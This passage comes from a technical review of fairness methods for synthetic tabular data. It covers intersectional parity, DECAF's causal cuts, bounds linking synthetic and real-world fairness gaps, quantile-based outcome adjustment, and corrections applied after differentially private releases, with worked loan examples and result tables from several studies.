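The AUROC was also higher in every case when the fairness step came first. The researchers attribute this to noise exaggerating outliers, which are then harder to correct. A drawback of this order, which the table doesn't show, is that the fairness step works on the real records before any noise protects them. The privacy guarantee for the whole procedure therefore depends on an extra mathematical assumption, with a constant that the researchers did not calculate.

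### Sex and race together

Most of these methods equalise outcomes across one attribute with two values. A table can satisfy parity for sex and for race and still treat some combinations very differently. In this one, the four combinations are equally large:

| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Race 2 | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

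Separate penalties on the gap between the sexes and the gap between the races are both zero here. Tiwald and colleagues warn that a generator trained with both penalties could produce such a pattern, which earlier work named "fairness gerrymandering". Bringing all four combinations of sex and race to 50% changes 20% of the probability, more than twice the change required for the loan table. Parity across the combinations guarantees parity for each attribute alone, but the reverse does not hold.

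The obvious remedy is to treat each combination of attributes as its own group. Tiwald and colleagues did this with sex and race on Adult. The rates of high income in the four groups moved much closer together but did not become equal, and they expect a heavier penalty would narrow the remaining gap. Choi and colleagues weighted faces using a reference set that differed from the biased set in both gender and hair colour. Women with black hair rose from 6.3% of the biased set to 22 of 100 generated faces, while women without black hair fell from 43.7% to 37 of 100. The average improvement over unweighted training was 32.5%, smaller than the 49% for gender alone on the set that was 90% women.

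Li, Liu and colleagues train the generator to minimise the mutual information between all the protected attributes taken together and all the sensitive outcomes taken together. This quantity is never smaller than the mutual information between any one attribute and any one outcome, so reducing it to zero removes the gaps in every outcome between groups, including groups defined by combinations of attributes. The generator also doesn't need retraining when someone wants to predict education instead of income.

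All of these remedies are limited by how few records some groups have. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and five age bands make 60 combinations. Rajabi and Garibay's generator estimates the gap from batches of 256 records, in which a group with a 1% share has two or three members on average. If half the group's members are approved overall, its approval rate in a single batch has a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, so a penalty based on that rate would mostly adjust the generator at random. Larger batches would make the estimate less noisy, but they can't make up for having too few members of a group in the training data.

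## Whether models trained on fair synthetic data are fair to real people

A lender who receives a synthetic table with equal approval rates across groups will probably use it to train a downstream model, which then makes decisions about real people. Those people's incomes, jobs and postcodes still correlate with their group, so the model can treat groups unequally even though approval rates were equal in its training data.

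### How parity gets lost

Suppose a bank approves 90% of high earners and 10% of low earners, regardless of group. High earners make up 80% of group A and 40% of group B, so the bank approves 74% of A and 42% of B. A publisher then shuffles the group column. In the shuffled table, both groups have an approval rate of 64%, and 68% of each group are high earners. A model trained on this table learns to approve anyone with a high income. If the publisher tests it on more shuffled records, it approves 68% of each group. Among real applicants, it approves 80% of A and 40% of B, a wider gap than the bank's.

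For this reason, Xu, Yuan and colleagues, who developed FairGAN, consider only tests on real data meaningful in practice. In their study, the designs that in effect filled in the sex column at random failed such a test.

In *Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*, Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues (2022) studied a more serious fairness method, TabFairGAN, which adds a penalty on the parity gap to a GAN's loss. They found that at most penalty weights, a classifier trained on its fair tables could still make unequal predictions on real data. The exceptions were very small penalties, which leave the table itself unfair, and very large ones, which make the generator collapse to the most common outcome.

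The gap in a synthetic table can be a very poor guide to the gap in the predictions of models trained on it, as Rajabi and Garibay's results for TabFairGAN show. Their tables were close to parity on average, but the predictions of decision trees trained on them kept 42% of the original gap on Adult, 48% on bank marketing, 51% on law school and 81% on COMPAS. Rajabi and Garibay also tested an older method that adjusts the features instead of the decisions. On the bank marketing data, its table had a gap of 0.122, compared with 0.001 for TabFairGAN, but the trees trained on the two tables had gaps of 0.050 and 0.060, a difference well within the variation between runs.

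Random relabelling shows how a correction to the decisions alone can fail. Suppose the publisher leaves the group column intact and turns 55% of B's refusals into approvals, chosen at random:

| Approved in the corrected table | High income | Low income | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Group B | 96% | 60% | 74% |

The table has parity between A and B. The most accurate model that uses both income and group approves every combination with an approval rate above 50%, so it approves 80% of A and everyone in B. If the lender removes the group column to avoid explicit discrimination, the model refuses all low earners, because only 38% of them have approvals in the table, and it approves 80% of A and 40% of B. The same table can therefore lead to a gap in approval rates of 0.20 in favour of B or 0.40 in favour of A, depending on whether the lender keeps the group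 column, which the publisher doesn't control.

### Judging data by the predictor they produce

Van Breugel and colleagues call a distribution Q fair with respect to the real distribution P if the best predictor trained on Q satisfies the chosen fairness condition for people drawn from P. This definition suits a publisher who expects users to care only about performance, because the most accurate model trained on Q is also fair. The shuffled table does not meet it, because the best predictor trained on that table approves 80% of the real members of A and 40% of the real members of B.

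Their generator, DECAF, works from a causal graph. Suppose the bank's decisions depend on four things:

- group → decision
- group → postcode → decision
- group → income → decision
- repayment history → decision

After training, the user cuts some of the links that lead into the decision, and which links depends on the definition of fairness. Unawareness requires only that the predictor not use the group directly. Conditional fairness requires parity within each level of a factor treated as legitimate, here income.

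| Link into the decision from | Unawareness | Conditional fairness | Statistical parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group | cut | cut | cut |
| Postcode | kept | cut | cut |
| Income | kept | kept | cut |
| Repayment history | kept | kept | kept |

After the parity cuts, the decision in the synthetic data depends only on repayment history, so the best predictor uses nothing else. Group doesn't affect repayment history in this graph, so its predictions for real people don't depend on group. The links from group to postcode and income stay in place. Cutting them would repeat the mistake of the shuffled table, because real applicants' postcodes would still reveal their group.

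DECAF generates each column with a separate small network that takes only that column's causes as input. A network trained with postcode as an input still needs a value for it after the link from postcode is cut, so DECAF supplies a substitute, such as one drawn at random from all postcodes or a fixed value chosen by the user. The synthetic applicant's original postcode stays in the table. In the two-column loan table, drawing the group at random gives both groups an approval rate of 51%, and always substituting "A" gives both 60%. These are the same two fair tables that different distance measures select, so the choice of substitute again determines who gains or loses. Because the links are cut at generation, one trained model can produce several tables that meet different definitions of fairness.

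Cutting the link from income discards more information than parity requires. A bank could approve the top 51% of earners within each group, which satisfies parity and still uses income. Van Breugel and colleagues prove that their cuts are both necessary and sufficient, but they assume that dependences never exactly cancel, a condition called faithfulness. Ranking people within their group relies on such a cancellation, because the higher income cutoff for A offsets A's higher incomes. It also requires the model to use the group explicitly, which violates unawareness.

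DECAF needs a causal graph, which can come from experts or from an algorithm that infers it from the data. For unawareness and parity, the graph doesn't have to be the true causal graph, as long as it correctly shows which columns are related. The basic method also assumes that the table records every common cause of its columns. DECAF cannot enforce equalized odds or equal opportunity, because they depend on the errors of a particular predictor.

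Abroshan and colleagues object that DECAF's output need not resemble the real data. In their example, a feature equals 0 in one group and m in the other, and the outcome is the feature plus noise. If m is large and DECAF always substitutes 0 for the feature, the synthetic outcomes look nothing like half the real ones. The objection is weaker if DECAF draws the substitute from the feature's real values, because the overall distribution of outcomes then stays the same and the KL divergence between the real and synthetic data stays below 1.4 however large m is. Abroshan and colleagues also call the proof of the main result incomplete, because it treats a probability under Q as if it were one under P. This flaw seems repairable, since the argument only requires that the best predictor use no column related to the group.

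### Tests on census and credit data

In the main experiment, van Breugel and colleagues used the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute and a graph from earlier research. For parity, they cut the links between income and seven columns: sex, marital status, relationship, education, occupation, type of employer and weekly hours. For conditional fairness, they cut only the links for sex, marital status and relationship, and treated the other four columns as legitimate. They kept the link from race to income in every version because the test concerned only sex. They trained a neural network on each synthetic table, tested it on 2,000 real people, and repeated the procedure ten times.

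Abroshan and colleagues later repeated the comparison with software from a replication study and a simpler classifier, logistic regression. They added their own generator, which is penalized when knowing a person's sex helps to predict the synthetic income. The table gives the results of both tests on real people.

| Training data | AUROC, original test | Parity gap, original test | AUROC, repeat | Parity gap, repeat |
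|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.807 | 0.180 | 0.885 | 0.187 |
| FairGAN | 0.766 | 0.097 | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| DECAF, no cuts | 0.781 | 0.198 | 0.802 | 0.347 |
| DECAF, unawareness | 0.765 | 0.054 | 0.801 | 0.294 |
| DECAF, conditional fairness | 0.769 | 0.039 | 0.745 | 0.039 |
| DECAF, parity | 0.672 | 0.001 | 0.687 | 0.011 |
| Abroshan and colleagues' generator | – | – | 0.833 | 0.022 |

Both tests support the cuts for conditional fairness and parity. In both, going from conditional fairness to parity also substantially reduced predictive performance. In the original test, this step removed a remaining gap of 0.038 and lowered AUROC by almost 10 points.

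The result for unawareness did not replicate. In the repeat, the gap stayed at 0.294, and a neural network gave almost the same figure, so the choice of classifier doesn't explain the difference. DECAF without cuts nearly doubled the gap in the repeat, from 0.187 to 0.347. The imperfectly fitted generator amplified the bias, and the cuts had to offset that before they could improve on the real data.

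The model in the last row comes close to parity and remains accurate, but it uses sex explicitly. Changing only the recorded sex of the people in the test moved its average prediction by 0.153, compared with 0.065 after training on real data and 0.003 with DECAF's parity cuts. A user who wants parity with little loss of accuracy may have to accept a model that treats otherwise identical men and women differently. Such a model may be hard to deploy, because Van Breugel and colleagues connect unawareness with the legal concept of direct discrimination.

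On Adult, every correction lowers measured accuracy, partly because accuracy is measured against the recorded incomes. In a second experiment, van Breugel and colleagues took real credit decisions and changed some approvals for one ethnic group into refusals. They trained generators on the altered records, then tested classifiers trained on the synthetic data against the original decisions. As the share of false refusals rose, the classifier trained on DECAF's uncut data became less accurate, while DECAF with cuts stayed among the best methods. A fairness correction can thus improve accuracy when the labels are wrong and the user knows where the error entered.

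### Bounds on the gap for real people

The earlier bound that links a predictor's parity gap to its error rate is the first of three propositions by Abroshan and colleagues, none of which needs a causal graph. In its general form, it also covers labels that fall short of parity. Let δ be the parity gap in the synthetic labels, ε the fraction of synthetic records that a predictor gets wrong, and τ the total variation distance between the synthetic and real distributions. Then:

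- the gap in predictions for synthetic people is at most δ + ε · (1/Q(A) + 1/Q(B));
- the error rate for real people is at most ε + 2τ;
- the gap in predictions for real people is at most the gap for synthetic people plus τ · h.

The constant h depends on the size of the groups:

h = 2 · [(2 + p_A)/p_A² + (2 + p_B)/p_B²],

where p_a is the smaller of group a's shares in the two distributions. If all three quantities, δ, ε and τ, are close to zero, the predictor is accurate and nearly fair in the real world.

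They are seldom close enough. For groups of 70% and 30%, h is 62. The smallest distance that parity allows in the two-column loan table is 0.09, which gives a bound of more than 5 on a gap that can't exceed 1. A tighter bound, with 1/P(A) + 1/P(B) in place of h, follows from the earlier result that a distance of τ moves a group's rate by at most τ/P(a). By similar reasoning, the error rate is at most ε + τ.

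| Share of the smaller group | h | Tighter constant | Distance that keeps the added gap below 0.1 (tighter constant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 62 | 4.8 | 0.021 |
| 5% | 1,647 | 21 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 40,206 | 101 | 0.001 |

The bounds weaken for small groups because the whole distance between the real and synthetic data could come from their records. Users need the bounds most for these groups because generators make their largest errors on them.

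The distance matters only for the group column and the columns that the predictor uses. If a generator copies those columns perfectly and corrects only the decisions, the predictions have the same gap for real people as for synthetic ones, so an audit on fresh synthetic records would reveal any unfairness. In the shuffled table, however, the relation between income and group has changed. The distance for those two columns is 0.168, so the tighter bound allows an added gap of up to 0.80. The actual gap is 0.40, but an audit on shuffled records finds no gap.

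Noisy labels weaken the bound on the synthetic gap. In the randomly relabelled table, income and group don't determine the decision, so even the best predictor misclassifies about 15% of the records. The bound is then 0.70, while the actual gap is 0.20. Real data have the same problem. Classifiers misclassify about 16% of people in Adult. Because women are only about a third of the dataset, errors at that rate contribute about 0.72 to the bound, so it would be weak even if the labels satisfied parity. Abroshan and colleagues suggest proving similar results for the best possible predictor instead of an accurate one.

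### Parity at every threshold

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and the user chooses the threshold for a favourable decision. Suppose half of group A have scores of 0.6 and half have 0.4, while half of B have 0.9 and half have 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier approves half of each group. If the lender becomes more cautious and raises the threshold to 0.8, it approves nobody in A and half of B. Krchova and colleagues therefore aim for strong statistical parity:

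P(score ≥ t | A) = P(score ≥ t | B) for every threshold t.

This is possible only if the scores have the same distribution in both groups. Their method first generates ordinary synthetic data and trains a classifier on it to estimate each person's probability of a favourable outcome. It then compares 100 evenly spaced quantiles of these probabilities in the two groups and fits a linear function that moves the disadvantaged group's quantiles towards the other group's. Finally, it draws new outcomes for the disadvantaged group from the adjusted probabilities. A woman near the top of the women's ranking gets roughly the same probability as a man near the top of the men's. The adjustment keeps the order within each group, which random relabelling blurs.

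A setting λ between 0 and 1 controls the mix of adjusted and original probabilities, and the user can change it without retraining the generator. The next table shows how the classifier CatBoost performed on real people after training on synthetic data generated with different values of λ. The gap is the average over 101 thresholds and ten synthetic datasets.

| λ | Gap, Adult | AUROC, Adult | Gap, Dutch census | AUROC, Dutch census |
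|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.197 | 0.921 | 0.293 | 0.911 |
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.918 | 0.217 | 0.909 |
| 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.912 | 0.143 | 0.901 |
| 0.75 | 0.045 | 0.902 | 0.068 | 0.886 |
| 1 | 0.012 | 0.890 | 0.020 | 0.863 |

Halving the gap lowers AUROC by only about one point, and removing the rest lowers it by another two to four. Three other kinds of classifier gave similar results. Krchova and colleagues report a maximum loss of 5 points, although their random forest on the Dutch data lost 6 compared with training on real records. These are the strongest results among the methods that change only the outcomes, and they come from tests on real, biased data.

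The method works only if the generator preserves the real distribution and the later model predicts about as well as the classifier that supplied the probabilities. The later model also needs the sex column. Without it, a man and a woman with the same job and education get the same score, so the adjustment for women can't offset the differences between the groups. The quantiles are easy to estimate in both datasets because each has thousands of women, but for a group of 30 people, 100 quantiles would mostly reflect chance. Because the full correction leaves men's outcomes unchanged, it raises women's recorded rate of high incomes on Adult from about 11% towards 30%, which makes the table a poor source on what women earn.

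### Corrections after a private release

A user who receives private synthetic data usually can't change the generator. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested what the user can still do. They compared training on real data with training on private synthetic data, each with and without a fairness correction. Their datasets were Adult (47,621 people), COMPAS (5,050), incomes in Utah (16,337) and 30,000 artificial records with known kinds of bias. They trained three kinds of classifier and tried corrections at three stages.

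- Before training, the user changes the table, for example by giving some records more weight.
- During training, the user changes the learning algorithm, for example by adding a fairness constraint.
- After training, the user changes the predictions. One such method, reject option classification, favours the disadvantaged group in cases where the classifier is unsure. Another changes some predictions at random until the groups have equal error rates, as equalized odds requires.

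The correction doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee if it uses only the synthetic table. Any calculation on the output of a differentially private method is also differentially private, as long as it doesn't use the original records.

Reweighting and the two methods that change predictions were the most reliable. Reweighting consistently reduced the parity gap but often made predictions less accurate. Changing the predictions tended to give the best balance between fairness and accuracy, and its results varied less with the amount of privacy noise. Corrections during training kept accuracy close to that of models trained on uncorrected private data but reduced disparities less. This ranking applies to AIM and MST, the two marginal-based generators in the benchmark, and may not hold for private GANs, whose output often contains less to correct.

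### Causal cuts in other generators

Van Breugel and colleagues suggested that their cuts would work in generators other than GANs but did not test this. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, 2026) applied the three sets of cuts to nine generators: three based on marginals, four GANs and two diffusion models. Six of the nine protect privacy and were run at ε = 1, 10 and 1,000. The study comprised 2,520 runs, covering two datasets, three choices of protected and legitimate columns, five random seeds and a version without cuts.

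GANs and diffusion models can use DECAF's method directly if each column has its own network. Marginal-based generators measure the joint frequencies of a list of column pairs and don't represent causal directions. Golob and colleagues therefore forbid any pair that would create an unwanted path between the protected attribute and the outcome. Forbidding these pairs uses none of the privacy budget because the generator never measures them.

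They trained random forests on the synthetic tables and tested them on data from real people. Where a dataset had several protected attributes, they reported the largest gap. Each cell gives the gap followed by AUROC. The private generators used ε = 10.

| Dataset and generators | No cuts | Unawareness | Conditional fairness | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, marginals | 0.210 / 0.794 | 0.192 / 0.795 | 0.125 / 0.737 | 0.103 / 0.640 |
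| Adult, GANs | 0.164 / 0.770 | 0.144 / 0.762 | 0.036 / 0.612 | 0.018 / 0.535 |
| Adult, diffusion | 0.159 / 0.805 | 0.159 / 0.805 | 0.039 / 0.622 | 0.025 / 0.493 |
| COMPAS, marginals | 0.234 / 0.662 | 0.192 / 0.666 | 0.178 / 0.644 | 0.168 / 0.626 |
| COMPAS, GANs | 0.254 / 0.653 | 0.216 / 0.649 | 0.219 / 0.620 | 0.160 / 0.554 |
| COMPAS, diffusion | 0.218 / 0.647 | 0.156 / 0.633 | 0.159 / 0.601 | 0.137 / 0.515 |

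The cuts for conditional fairness and parity narrowed the average gap in all three families, so the method doesn't depend on DECAF's design. The cut for unawareness had little effect on the Adult dataset, as in the repeat by Abroshan and colleagues. In one set of 15 comparisons, it changed nothing because the private graph already had no direct link between the protected attribute and income.

Lost information probably explains why diffusion data, which Golob and colleagues highlight as the fairest, produced such a small gap on Adult. After the parity cuts, a classifier trained on that data had an AUROC of 0.493, no better than guessing. The researchers had excluded generators whose data were nearly useless before the cuts, but they did not repeat the test afterwards. On COMPAS, the corresponding classifier was also close to guessing (0.515) but still had a gap of 0.137, so near-random predictions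 can still differ between groups. The marginal-based generators kept more of the information but also more of the gap.

The damage hardly shows in a standard fidelity score. Averaged over all pairs of columns, the parity cuts changed the distance from the real data by only 0.004, although AUROC fell by about 0.15 on average. Most pairs don't include the outcome, so the average dilutes the change that matters for prediction. Each cut for conditional fairness also lowered AUROC about two and a half times as much in the GANs and diffusion models as in the marginal-based generators. Golob and colleagues attribute this to the substitute values, which give a trained network combinations that weren't in its training data. A marginal-based generator avoids this problem because it fits its model after the exclusion.

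Privacy noise made little difference to the average parity gap after the cuts. With conditional fairness, the gap stayed between 0.09 and 0.13 at all three privacy levels. But the average gap doesn't measure accuracy within small groups, where noise does most of its harm. One of the private GANs failed in 168 of 360 runs, giving every synthetic person the same outcome.

Golob and colleagues also ran their cuts in Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark, using data from MST and a classifier called XGBoost. These are some of the parity gaps at ε = 10:

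| Correction | Where it acts | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.073 | 0.190 |
| Reweighting | Synthetic table | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| Reject option | Predictions | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Equalized odds | Predictions | 0.015 | 0.023 |
| Conditional fairness cuts | Generator | 0.029 | 0.155 |
| Parity cuts | Generator | 0.006 | 0.148 |

The parity cuts did best on Adult, but changing the predictions did far better on COMPAS. Both results are weak evidence about useful models, because no classifier was more than one percentage point more accurate than always predicting the more common outcome.

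The better place to correct bias also depends on who controls the later steps. A bank that trains its own model can adjust the predictions and check them on its own applicants. Abroshan and colleagues found that a method for fair training on real data gave more accurate predictions than training on their synthetic data, at similar parity gaps, so a bank with real records may not need a fair synthetic table. A statistical office that publishes a table can't make its users apply a correction, and Golob and colleagues favour cuts in the generator because the correction is then part of the data users receive.

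Such a publisher may have to choose the cuts without knowing much about the people the model will be used on. Van Breugel and van der Schaar point out that fair predictions require knowing where the model will be used. The parity cuts in the loan graph left repayment history in place because it was unrelated to group among the first bank's applicants. At a bank where group B has shorter histories because it has had less access to credit, a model trained on the same table would approve group B's applicants less often.
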